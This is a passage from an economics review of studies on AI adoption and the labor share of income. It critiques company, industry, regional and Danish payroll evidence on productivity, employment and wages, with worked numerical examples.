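Both studies also hold each company's net profit margin constant, which can hide a shift of income from workers to owners. Suppose AI lets a company cut pay from 13 to 11 for every 100 of revenue, and its profit rises from 8 to 10. The regression compares it with other companies that earn 10, so it can attribute much of the fall in pay to the higher margin instead of to AI.

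The two studies have more similar findings on how the labor share might rise. Zhu and colleagues found that a one-unit increase in their AI measure (nearly a tripling of terms) was associated with 6.6% more technical and research staff and 1.8% more employees overall, with no significant change in the number of production, sales and finance staff. The Guangzhou study found that companies with more AI patents employed a larger proportion of graduates, technicians and researchers. But the findings differ on where the effect is strongest. Zhu and colleagues found none in labor-intensive industries such as textiles and food, whereas the Guangzhou researchers found a larger effect in labor-intensive companies. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues define labor intensity by industry and the Guangzhou researchers define it by company.

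AI may not be the only technology that raises labor share. Xue, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Does digital technology increase the labor income share of enterprises?*, found that digital technology in general raised the labor share of Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2021. They attributed the rise to a more skilled workforce and easier access to finance. If companies had to hire engineers to build and run earlier AI and digital systems, that could help explain the higher labor share. A company that buys chatbot subscriptions may need to hire far fewer people, so the Chinese results are weak evidence about generative AI.

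### Productivity and pay in European firms

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper by Aldasoro and colleagues, combines survey answers on AI use with company accounts for more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States. It covers AI in general, not only generative AI.

Firms that are already doing well may be more likely to adopt AI. To address this, Aldasoro and colleagues matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict whether the European firm would adopt. A French machinery maker's good year cannot have caused similar American firms to adopt AI, so the prediction leaves out much of what is specific to the French firm.

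The method still assumes that American adoption is linked to European productivity only through AI. If worldwide demand for one kind of machinery is booming, American and European firms that make it may adopt more AI and also sell more per worker. The estimated effect of AI would then include some of the effect of the boom.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that adoption raised labor productivity by 4% in the short run and left employment unchanged. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms and were larger when firms also invested in software, data or training. Workers at adopting firms earned higher wages.

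The labor share rises only if pay grows faster than the 4% gain in output per worker. The BIS summary gives no figure for the raise. From a starting point of 60%, the share would fall to 57.7% with no raise and to 58.8% with a 2% raise, but rise to 60.6% with a 5% raise. This assumes that value added per worker grew as fast as measured productivity. If productivity means sales per worker, a firm that also bought more from suppliers could have a smaller gain in value added.

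### Capital deepening

The effect on pay depends partly on why output per worker rose. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4% to capital deepening, an increase in capital per worker. If that is the whole explanation, the task-based model's elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, σ, gives a prediction. When firms pay workers according to what an extra worker produces, and the division of tasks stays the same:

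New labor share = 60% × 1.04<sup>1/σ − 1</sup>

At σ = 1 the labor share stays at 60%, because pay rises in step with output. At σ = 0.8, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use for industries, pay rises 5% and the share reaches 60.6%, because extra machines make each worker more valuable when the two cannot easily replace each other. But a single firm may not raise pay this much, because its wages depend largely on what other employers offer. If the new equipment takes over workers' tasks, the labor share falls in the model.

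In their abstract, Aldasoro and colleagues infer capital deepening from the absence of job losses. But constant employment is not enough to show this, because a firm that produces more with the same staff might have more capital or might be using the same capital better.

Baslandze and colleagues separated these two explanations for American firms with a standard formula:

Growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + growth in total factor productivity

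Here α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3 for most firms, and total factor productivity growth is the productivity growth that capital deepening does not explain. The surveyed executives, mostly chief financial officers, reported how much AI had changed their firms' revenue, staff and capital. Capital deepening accounted for only about 15% of the productivity gain.

Executives at firms with at least 500 employees estimated that in 2025 AI raised the value of property and equipment by 0.60% and reduced headcount by 0.01%, which implies that capital per worker rose 0.61%. With a weight of 0.3 on capital, that accounts for 0.18 percentage points of the roughly 1.05% rise in revenue per worker, or about a sixth.

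By the same formula, a 4% gain that came entirely from capital would require about 14% more capital per worker, which is a lot for AI alone. The European adopters may have bought other equipment and software at the same time, and some of the gain may come from those purchases. Or they may use capital better, in which case capital deepening doesn't explain the gain.

The firms that Baslandze and colleagues studied mostly rent AI, so it doesn't appear among their assets. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at larger ones. The median smaller firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm $258. Baslandze and colleagues contrast this with the 1990s, when firms across the economy bought computers and software, and capital contributed about as much to productivity growth as efficiency did. Today a few large technology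 companies own most of the equipment, and the fees that other firms pay them become part of the technology companies' value added. A shift in income toward those companies could lower the national labor share even if it never appeared in a typical adopter's accounts.

### What executives attribute to AI

Baslandze and colleagues' survey also comes closest to measuring the labor share of current adopters. It asked executives about headcount, labor cost per worker and revenue, which are enough to estimate labor's share of revenue. The table adds the average changes they reported in headcount and labor cost per worker, then subtracts the average change in revenue. The last column shows the percentage change in the share, not the change in percentage points.

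| Firms and year | Headcount | Labor cost per worker | Revenue | Labor's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 employees, 2025 | −0.01% | −0.06% | +0.54% | −0.6% |
| 500 or more, 2025 | −0.01% | −0.03% | +1.04% | −1.1% |
| Fewer than 500, expected 2026 | +0.08% | −0.36% | +1.82% | −2.1% |
| 500 or more, expected 2026 | −0.70% | −0.28% | +1.83% | −2.8% |

In 2025, executives saw almost no effect of AI on jobs or pay, so nearly all the fall in labor share comes from higher revenue. A large firm that spent 30% of its revenue on staff would now spend 29.7%.

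The change is bigger when measured against value added. Suppose the same firm has revenue of 100, purchases of 50 and a payroll of 30, for a labor share of 60%. With the 2025 changes for large firms, including a 0.03% rise in non-labor costs, value added grows by about 2% while payroll hardly changes, so the labor share falls to 58.8%. This is the pattern people worry about when they say capital gets the gains, although it is based on executives' estimates.

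Those estimates are rough. Executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%", and Baslandze and colleagues used the middle of each band and counted "little to no change" as zero, so a small raise for everyone would not show up in the average. Executives may also not attribute a raise to AI, even when gains from AI helped fund it. Either problem would make the labor share appear to fall more than it did. The averages also include firms that had not invested in AI. Among firms that had, Baslandze and colleagues found larger gains in revenue per worker in 2025, between 0.8% and 1.5% depending on the sector.

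The American wage results are hard to reconcile with the European ones. Aldasoro and colleagues found higher wages at European adopters, while the American executives reported that AI had slightly lowered labor cost per worker. Adopters may pay more for reasons unrelated to AI, such as employing more graduates. The European firms may also have used AI for longer, giving pay more time to respond.

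When asked directly, executives estimated that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers on revenue and headcount implied a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay before better work brings in more revenue. If so, labor's share of revenue will fall further as that revenue arrives, unless pay also rises. But some of the extra output may never become revenue, because customers may receive it as lower prices or better service.

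The gains in revenue per worker were most closely linked to using AI to develop products or reach customers. Firms that used it mainly to cut labor costs did not have significantly larger gains. This helps explain why jobs changed so little. However, a firm that finds customers with AI may be taking them from a competitor. Its labor share would fall as its revenue grew, and the competitor's might rise as the competitor lost revenue.

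### Listed companies after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini use company accounts instead of executives' estimates and can separate the years before and after ChatGPT's release for their 1,296 matched pairs of adopters and non-adopters.

Before the fourth quarter of 2022, adopters' revenue grew about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly than matched firms' revenue, and their revenue per employee grew 1.4 points more slowly. Employment growth did not differ significantly. Rice and Guerrini interpret the slower growth as an investment phase, in which companies pay for data and reorganization before they see any benefit.

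| Outcome for adopters compared with matched companies | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Approximate 95% interval, after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment growth | −0.3 points | −0.7 points | −1.3 to −0.1 |
| Revenue growth | −1.8 points | +0.7 points | −0.9 to +2.4 |
| Growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points | −0.1 to +3.3 |
| Profit margin | −0.4 points | +2.2 points | −0.1 to +4.5 |

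After ChatGPT's release, only the slowdown in employment is significant at the 5% level. The gains in revenue per employee and in the profit margin (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, divided by revenue) are significant only at the 10% level, and their confidence intervals include small losses. The margin also fails its pre-trend test (p = 0.03), so the later difference may just continue one that existed before adoption.

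Rice and Guerrini have no payroll data, so they cannot calculate a labor share. Labor's share of revenue equals average pay divided by revenue per employee, so headcount affects the share only by changing those two figures. If revenue per employee did grow 1.6 points faster, average pay would also have to grow 1.6 points faster for labor's share to keep pace with the share at the matched companies. Slower hiring could raise average pay by itself, for example if companies stopped recruiting lower-paid juniors and kept their senior staff.

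The change in margin would be better evidence about labor share if the estimate were reliable, because a higher margin usually implies a lower labor share unless pay also rises. Take the firm with revenue of 100, purchases of 50, pay of 30 and earnings of 20. If its margin rose by 2.2 points entirely because pay fell, its labor share would fall from 60% to 55.6%. If the margin rose by the same amount entirely because purchases fell, the share would still fall, to 57.5%, because value added would be higher and pay the same. But the margin estimate failed its pre-trend test, so it is too weak to support the conclusion that labor share fell.

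Rice and Guerrini suggest that companies began to use AI to replace labor after ChatGPT's release. They cite a change in how adopters use AI. In 2015, about 80% of the AI statements they could classify concerned products for customers. By the end of 2025, 46% covered both products and internal work, the largest group, and about 20% covered only internal work.

The estimates for the two periods, however, are based on partly different companies. Companies that adopted AI before late 2018 affect only the earlier estimates, and those that adopted it after ChatGPT's release affect only the later ones. A difference between the two sets of estimates could therefore reflect a change in which companies adopted AI rather than a change in its effects.

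Over the whole period, the slowdown in employment was 1.9 points a year among medium-sized adopters, and smaller and not statistically significant among small and large ones. Medium-sized adopters also had slower revenue growth and took on more debt than their matches. A company under financial pressure might cut hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, although matching on past debt and growth makes that explanation less likely.

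### Freelancers outside the payroll

These payroll and headcount figures exclude freelancers, whom firms record as suppliers. When a firm replaces freelancers with AI, its labor share of value added falls, as the earlier example showed, but its labor share of revenue stays the same because neither payroll nor sales change. The main Chinese estimates and the calculation from the American survey use revenue, so they would not show this loss of work.

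In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens found that more than half of the firms that paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the second quarter of 2022 paid them nothing three years later. Between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, the firms that had relied most on freelancers cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the firms that had relied on them least, and raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. The ratio of these figures is about 5 cents of new AI spending for each dollar of lost freelance work, compared with the 3 cents that Stevens estimates directly.

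The savings are probably smaller than either figure implies. Stevens counts only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, so he misses spending on AI from Google or Microsoft. He also cannot observe the cost of engineers hired to run AI systems. At 3 cents on the dollar, the labor share in the earlier freelancer example fell to 54.7%. If that firm also paid 2 to a new employee for part of the work, the share would be 56.5%.

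AI may not have caused all of the drop in freelance spending. The heaviest users of freelancers already had unusually high freelance spending at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT. Stevens also chose this group by its spending in a single quarter, so it may include firms that were in the middle of a one-off project. Their spending would have fallen when the project ended, even without AI.

Studies of the freelancers themselves make an effect of AI more plausible. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe one in which freelancers in exposed writing occupations had 2% fewer jobs and 5% lower earnings a month after ChatGPT's release. In another, demand for writing jobs on a freelance platform fell 30% relative to manual work, and demand for software and web development fell 21%. Some freelancers found new work by offering services that use AI, and this work would not appear in their former clients'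 accounts either.

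## Labor share in industries and regions that use more AI

Statistics for whole industries and regions include pay and value added, so researchers can calculate a labor share from them. They also cover firms that most company studies miss, such as new firms, unlisted firms and those that lose customers to adopters. But they do not show which firms adopted AI, so researchers can only compare industries or regions where firms are more likely to use it with those where firms are less likely to.

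### More exposed industries in the same state

Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used official records for 2017 to 2024 that cover over 95% of US employers. They treated each industry in each state as a separate cell and calculated its exposure to generative AI from its mix of jobs before the pandemic. For example, oil companies in Texas employ a different mix of programmers and bid writers than those in Oklahoma, so the two cells have different exposure.

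The comparison controls for changes that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year. Suppose oil output grew 5% nationwide in one year, and Texas industries typically grew 3 points faster than the same industries elsewhere. The controls then predict about 8% growth for Texas oil. If it grew 10%, the study tests whether AI exposure explains the other 2 points.

Makridis and Johnston report in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that by 2024 one standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill. If exposure follows a bell curve, a cell one standard deviation above the average is more exposed than about five in six cells. The paper's abstract puts the output gain at 7%, without giving a year. Both figures could be right if 7% is the average gain since 2021 and 10% is the gain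 in 2024, but neither the abstract nor the article explains the difference.

### How much of the gain workers received

Makridis and Johnston assume that wages start at about 60% of output. The table applies their estimates to a cell with output of 100 and adds a column showing what would have kept the labor share constant.

| | Before | With one standard deviation more exposure | If the labor share had stayed the same |
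|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Wage bill | 60 | 62.9 | 66 |
| Left after pay | 40 | 47.1 | 44 |
| Labor share | 60% | 57.2% | 60% |

Workers received 29 cents of each dollar of new output. The labor share fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 4.7% of its original level. Makridis and Johnston report a fall of five percentage points in their article. They appear to have subtracted the 10% growth in output from the 4.8% growth in the wage bill, which gives a percentage change, and then reported it in percentage points. In the abstract, they write only that their results "suggest" a lower labor share.

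Average pay rose about 0.9%, because most of the growth in the wage bill came from hiring. Output per worker rose about 5.9%, so workers received roughly a seventh of the productivity gain as higher pay.

The 29 cents also depends on the assumptions. If the labor share started at 52.8%, the national figure for the second quarter of 2026, workers would have received 25 cents. If output rose 7% and the wage bill still rose 4.8%, they would have received 41 cents and the labor share would have fallen only to 58.8%. The rest includes wear on equipment, taxes on production and the income of the self-employed, although the article implies that it is all profit.

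Johnston and Makridis measure real output, which leaves out price changes, and these affect the labor share. If prices in the more exposed cells had fallen 4.7% relative to the others, nominal output would have risen only 4.8% and the labor share would not have changed. This matters less if the output figures come from the state accounts of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). The BEA uses the same national prices for an industry in every state, so the study's controls would cancel out the price adjustment.

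### Which workers gained

Johnston and Makridis also distinguish augmenting exposure, where AI makes people more productive but still needs their judgment, from automating exposure, where AI can do tasks alone. Employment rose about 4% where exposure was augmenting, and wages rose too. Where exposure was automating, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly, which suggests lower pay per worker.

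This fits the task-based model, in which workers do worse when machines take over their tasks than when tools help them. But the employment and wage results alone cannot show which kind of exposure lowered the labor share, because that also depends on how much output each kind added. Makridis and Johnston acknowledge that the boundary between the two kinds shifts as AI improves. AI may now automate some of the work they classed as augmented.

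Their example of augmentation is radiology, where AI marks suspicious areas on scans but doctors still make the diagnosis. US hospitals offered a record 1,451 radiology training places in 2025, 5.2% more than the year before. The increase shows that AI has not ended demand for radiologists, but it is weak evidence that AI raised demand, which also depends on how many scans patients need.

Johnston and Makridis studied pay using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which has data on individual workers. Hourly wages began to rise in 2022, a year after output and employment. By 2023–2024, wages were 1.0% to 1.1% higher for each standard deviation of exposure. The gain was 1.4% for college graduates and 0.46% for other workers. By age, it was 1.4% for people aged 22 to 30 and 0.95% for those aged 31 to 65. Black workers gained more than average, and women slightly more than men.

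The wage gains were much larger when the estimates included moves between occupations. Makridis and Johnston conclude that much of the gain came from workers moving into better-paid jobs in exposed industries, rather than from raises in the jobs they already had. A worker who stays in the same job could therefore gain much less than the average.

Johnston and Makridis also split the states by how often workers changed jobs in 2016–2019. AI exposure raised employment in high-turnover states but had almost no effect in low-turnover states, where wage gains were also smaller. Makridis and Johnston recommend removing barriers to changing jobs, such as strict occupational licensing. But high-turnover states may also have faster population growth or cheaper land for new offices, so the split does not show that licensing reform would produce similar gains.

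New firms may explain part of the employment growth. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that industries more exposed to generative AI had 20% more startup formation after the technology spread, and that the new firms added to industry employment and wages. A young firm often spends more on staff than it produces in value added, so more startups would tend to raise an industry's labor share at first. Startups that later grow into firms with high profits and few employees would lower it.

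### Growth that began before ChatGPT

The gains in output and employment began in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Makridis and Johnston argue that businesses were already using generative AI through products such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, the marketing tool Jasper and Microsoft software based on GPT-3. They also point out that venture capital investment in AI startups rose 139% in 2021.

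Use of these products was probably too limited to explain gains across whole industries. GitHub opened Copilot to a limited group of programmers in mid-2021 and to everyone only a year later. Investment in startups reflects investors' expectations rather than how much customers were using the products. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compiles Census surveys showing that 4.8% of US companies used any kind of AI in 2021, compared with 3.4% in 2018.

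If 5% of companies in an industry use AI and they are of average size, each has to raise its output by 20% to raise the industry's output by 1%. AI users tend to be larger than average, so the required gain would be smaller, but still a lot to expect from the tools of 2021.

Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to generative AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and in 2021 many firms were reorganizing around remote work. The controls remove any effect this had on a whole industry or state, but not, for example, the advantage that the engineering industry had in states where it employs many designers over states where more of its staff work on building sites. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain a fall in junior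 hiring that otherwise appeared to come from AI.

Johnston and Makridis provide good evidence that output grew faster than pay in exposed industries, but weaker evidence that generative AI was the reason. A better test would measure how much the gap widened after 2022, when many more firms began to use AI.

### The US industries that use AI most

Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the BEA, calculated the labor share directly in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*. They compared 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023, using survey data on AI use instead of estimated exposure. They classified an industry as AI-intensive if it was in one of the five sectors with the highest AI use in 2022: information, real estate and rental, professional services, management of companies, and education.

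The measure is rough. It covers all AI, not only generative AI, and counts companies that had only tested it. The top group includes sectors where as few as 7.1% of companies reported using AI, and about a quarter of all companies surveyed did not know whether they used it. The information sector also includes companies that sell AI, so the study cannot separate the effects of using AI from the effects of selling it.

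Highfill and Samuels define the labor share as pay divided by gross output, which includes the goods and services an industry buys from others. They found that in 2022 and 2023 the share fell 1.1 percentage points a year more in AI-intensive industries than in others, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.8 points. But when they tested the level of the share instead of its yearly change, they found a drop of only 0.15 points, with an interval from a 2.0-point drop to a 1.7-point rise.

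| Industry average | AI-intensive, through 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–2023 | Others, through 2021 | Others, 2022–2023 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share of gross output | 35.76% | 34.52% | 30.95% | 29.85% | −0.15 points |
| Yearly change in labor share | −0.12 points | −0.89 points | −0.12 points | +0.21 points | −1.10 points |
| Yearly change in capital share | +0.18 points | +0.93 points | +0.20 points | +0.10 points | +0.84 points |
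| Yearly growth in output prices | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 5.6% | −2.3 points |

The level test compares the average labor share in 2022 and 2023 with the average over the previous 25 years, while the change test measures movement from one year to the next. If the labor share in AI-intensive industries fell by 1.1 points relative to other industries in each of the two years, its two-year average was 1.65 points below its 2021 level. That two-year average was only 0.15 points below the long-run average, so the 2021 share must have been about 1.5 points above the long-run average, relative to other industries.

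The fall may therefore have been largely a return to normal. The pandemic hiring boom would have raised the labor share of technology and professional firms in 2021, and many of them slowed hiring in 2022. Technology firms also pay some staff partly in stock, which lost value when the market fell that year. But the fall could have continued past the long-run average, and data for 2024 onward would show whether it did.

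About 70% of the 1.1-point effect comes from the labor share falling faster in AI-intensive industries, and the rest comes from other industries, where it rose after a long decline. In AI-intensive industries, labor's share of gross output fell 0.89 points a year and capital's rose 0.93 points, so income moved almost one for one from workers to capital. Labor's share of value added there fell about 1.4 points a year. College-educated workers accounted for about two thirds of the estimated effect.

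Even if the fall was real, there is little data to link it to AI. The estimate rests on 22 observations, covering 11 AI-intensive industries in only five sectors over two years. Standard errors are often too small when so few groups are treated, so the true interval is probably wider than 0.4 to 1.8 points. Highfill and Samuels also caution that their results do not show causation.

### Slower price growth

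Output prices in AI-intensive industries grew 2.3 points a year more slowly than the comparison predicted. Price growth in these industries rose from 1.2% a year before 2022 to 2.3% afterward. The estimate is negative because price growth elsewhere rose much more, from 2.2% to 5.6%, so it is not clear evidence that AI lowered costs and competition passed the savings on to customers.

Inflation surged worldwide in 2022, partly because energy and materials became more expensive. In 2022 and 2023, AI-intensive industries spent about 4% of gross output on materials, compared with 24% in other industries, and less than 1% on energy, compared with 3%. A software publisher or a university would therefore have had smaller price increases than a food manufacturer even if none of them had used AI.

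Highfill and Samuels split price growth into the effects of input prices and productivity:

Output price growth = contributions of capital, labor and purchased inputs − growth in total factor productivity

In AI-intensive industries, labor contributed 1.13 points a year less to price growth than the comparison predicted, and materials 0.19 points less. Capital contributed 0.98 points more, although that estimate is not statistically significant, and services 0.18 points more. Together these differences lowered price growth by only about 0.16 points, so nearly all of the 2.3-point gap in price growth comes from faster growth in total factor productivity.

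In their earlier study, Highfill and Samuels estimated this productivity advantage at 2.1 points a year. When they defined AI-intensive sectors by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, finance replaced education in the top group and the advantage fell to 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant. The price gap stayed at about 2.4 points. They did not report labor share results under the 2018 definition.

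The result for labor input held up better. Under either definition, labor input contributed about 0.8 points a year less to output growth in AI-intensive industries, which suggests that these industries used less labor than others to grow. In the 2022 version, hours worked by people under 25 rose relative to those of workers aged 25 to 44, while their relative hourly pay fell. This is unexpected if AI mainly replaces entry-level staff, but the data combine every occupation in an industry, so a fall in exposed junior jobs might not show up.

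If AI did slow price growth, customers received part of the gain. Johnston and Makridis could not have detected this, because their controls remove price changes that affect an industry nationwide. Their split of each dollar, 29 cents to workers and 71 cents to others, covers only income that stayed in the industry.

### Measuring actual use of AI

Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, measured AI use from workers' own reports instead of exposure scores. They used Gallup Workforce Panel data from 2025 and early 2026 to compare output and employment from 2016 to 2024 across industries in each state. After 2020, output grew faster in the state industries where more workers used AI frequently. Employment also tended to be higher in those industries, but the estimates were imprecise.

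In an article republished by interest.co.nz, Makridis reported that each additional percentage point in the share of workers who used AI daily or several times a week was associated with 0.1% to 0.2% more output and 0.2% to 0.4% more employment.

These figures imply a different change in the labor share from the one in Johnston and Makridis. At the middle of each range, a cell whose share of frequent users is 10 points higher has 1.5% higher output and 3% higher employment, so its output per worker is lower. If average pay is the same, a labor share of 60% rises to 60.9%. But the employment estimates are too imprecise for this to outweigh the evidence for a fall.

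Another problem is that Makridis and colleagues measured AI use after the growth they wanted to explain. A fast-growing industry may have had more money for AI tools, or hired more young people who already used them. The link with output growth did not appear when they used employers' answers to the Census survey instead. They call their results descriptive rather than causal.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed study, found that since late 2022 labor productivity had grown faster in industries where more firms used AI. But adoption explained little of the national pickup in productivity growth, most of which came from a small set of industries. The study did not measure pay, so it cannot show whether the labor share fell.

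### AI patents and labor share in Europe

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, studied a period before generative AI. They measured AI innovation by the number of AI patents in each region and the labor share by labor income as a share of regional GDP. The data cover 238 regions in 21 countries, with labor share changes from 2000 to 2017, according to the economists' own summary, reposted by Naked Capitalism as *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour* (2026).

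Minniti and colleagues estimate that when a region's AI innovation doubled, its labor share fell by 0.5% to 1.6%, or 0.26 to 0.83 percentage points from the average share of 52%. They also estimate that AI may have lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 points. These figures are about a third of the effect of a doubling, so they probably reflect a smaller increase in patents. Venturini, in *AI Innovation and the Labour Share*, describes the effect so far as "quantitatively modest".

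Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2024) explain the method in *Unslicing the pie*, an earlier version of the study. They first controlled for other technologies, investment, population changes and market concentration. They then treated a region's first AI patent as an event and compared the change in its labor share with the change in regions that never had an AI patent. They interpret the result as causal.

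Regions that produce AI patents probably differ from those that never do. They may have universities, large technology firms and fast-growing industries, which could have lowered their labor share even without AI. The controls account for some of these differences, but a region may also start patenting AI just as its economy shifts toward more profitable industries.

The study also has the same weakness as the Guangzhou study of Chinese companies, because patents show where people invent AI, not where firms use it. A company that patents an AI system may earn more profit from licensing it, which would lower the labor share in its home region even if no local firm used the system to replace workers. Its customers may be in other regions, where any effect on the labor share would not show up as an effect of local patents.

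The decline in labor share was largest for high- and medium-skilled workers, mainly because of lower pay rather than lost jobs. For low-skilled workers, modest job growth partly offset lower pay. In a follow-up study, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) found that AI innovation reduced the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled workers' wage costs by nearly 7%, with pay and employment each contributing about half. By contrast, Johnston and Makridis found that college graduates had the largest wage gains in the United States after 2021. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the European studies measure the invention of earlier kinds of AI.

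### US regions before generative AI

Two studies of US commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, found that earlier AI reduced employment. Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) covered 2000 to 2020 and measured exposure by the growth of AI-related jobs. To separate the effect of AI from other local changes, they combined AI adoption in each industry with the zone's mix of industries. For example, a zone with many finance jobs counts as more exposed if finance firms across the country adopted AI.

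They found that exposure lowered employment, and that services accounted for more of the decline than manufacturing. Low-skilled and production workers lost the most, while employment rose for the highest-paid workers and those in science and technology jobs. Huang (2024), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, used a similar method for 2010 to 2021 and found larger declines in employment where firms adopted more AI.

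Neither commuting-zone study estimates the labor share, but both results conflict with the 3.9% employment gain that Johnston and Makridis found for 2024. Generative AI may create more work than earlier systems did, or the difference may come from the methods. Johnston and Makridis compare the same industry in different states, while the commuting-zone studies compare local economies as a whole and so include jobs lost in other industries nearby.

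## What Danish payroll records show, and what a null result rules out

Researchers can link AI use to monthly pay and hours for every employee in Denmark, which is hard to do with state and industry statistics, but they know little about what adopting firms earned afterward. Two studies based on these records reached different conclusions about jobs. One found no detectable effect of adoption through December 2024. The other followed firms into late 2025 and found that early adopters had fewer employees than they would have had if their earlier growth had continued.

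### Workers who use chatbots

For their 2024 survey, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development. About 22% completed it. To check whether keen AI users were more likely to respond, Humlum and Vestergaard offered randomly chosen groups larger prizes for taking part. The larger prizes brought in more respondents, but those groups reported about the same use of AI as the others.

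Humlum and Vestergaard used linked payroll records to compare chatbot users with non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbot use. The non-users were in the same occupation and of similar age, sex and experience. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than these non-users, and other users earned about 4% more.

The users already earned more before ChatGPT's release, and those gaps did not change afterward, so it would be a mistake to attribute them to AI from the 2024 figures alone. The difference-in-differences estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero, and they rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after the release. The month-by-month estimates, which do not adjust for the users' slightly faster earnings growth before ChatGPT, rule out effects larger than 3%.

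An average effect of zero could include gains for the heaviest users, so Humlum and Vestergaard tested several groups separately. They found no detectable change in earnings for people who used chatbots daily, had started within a year of ChatGPT's release, or reported saving more than an hour a day. They also found none for people who reported better or more creative work, or for those whose employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both a company chatbot and training. No single occupation had a significant change either, although those estimates are much less precise. Consistent with the payroll records, 97.7% of users reported that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

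### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Total employment moved in parallel in the two groups, and the estimates rule out differences of more than 2%. Wage bills also moved in parallel. Hiring and departures did not change, and people who had worked at an encouraging workplace before ChatGPT worked the same number of hours afterward as their counterparts elsewhere.

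The test for young workers was stricter. In the 11 occupations, the share of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8% between October 2022 and December 2024, much like the decline among young Americans. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an effect of more than a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Since about 43% of workplaces did, adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or almost a quarter of the decline. Most of the decline must have another cause. Firms may have hired fewer young people because the economy was weaker, or because they expected AI to do the work later.

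### New tasks and new occupations

Workers' tasks changed even though pay and headcount did not. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average, and 85% of those who saved time spent it on other tasks. About 17% of users whose employers had promoted chatbots in some way had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers had not.

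In the task-based model, new tasks for people raise the labor share only if customers pay for the result. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or making sure that its use met ethical and legal standards, and 26% involved building AI into existing work. Many teachers, for example, reported that they now had to detect homework written by AI, a new task that does not increase what the school produces. Ten percent of the teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work of this kind.

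The only change that appeared in the payroll records was that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, the time they worked in their latest occupation had grown more than non-users' had, by about 4% of a full-time job. Earnings of the users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But people who change jobs often get a raise, and a newcomer may use a chatbot because the job is unfamiliar, so this gap is not an estimate of AI's effect. There were also too few switchers to raise the average user's earnings.

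### Firms that first used AI in 2023

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by researchers at Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, starts from firms instead of workers. It links firms that first used AI in 2023 to the monthly payroll register and compares them with firms in the same narrowly defined industry that reported no AI use. These first-time users can be identified because Statistics Denmark kept the AI questions in its annual survey of firms' technology in 2022, when Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, dropped them. The missing year prevents this elsewhere in Europe.

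Adopters were larger and employed more people in exposed occupations. To account for this, Bonin and colleagues estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and about 11% below by late 2025.

All of the shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which were about 15% below trend by late 2025. A firm that had 40 employees and was growing 5% a year would have had 46 after three years. A 15% shortfall leaves it with 39, so it has stopped growing but hardly cut any jobs. This fits Bonin and colleagues' finding that adopters hired fewer people and did not lay off more. The number of employees with less than two years at the firm fell to about 24% below trend.

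The shortfall was larger among young graduates. At adopters, employment in exposed occupations was about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Large adopters also moved toward less exposed occupations, but their total headcount stayed on trend. Average pay did not respond to adoption.

The size of the shortfall depends on the trend, which comes from the years of the pandemic hiring boom. If adopters' growth in those years was further above normal than that of other firms in their industry, they would have fallen behind the projected path even without AI. An excess of about 4 percentage points a year would produce the whole 11% shortfall and make the gap widen steadily, as it did. Adopters and non-adopters followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is a weak check because the trends come from those same years.

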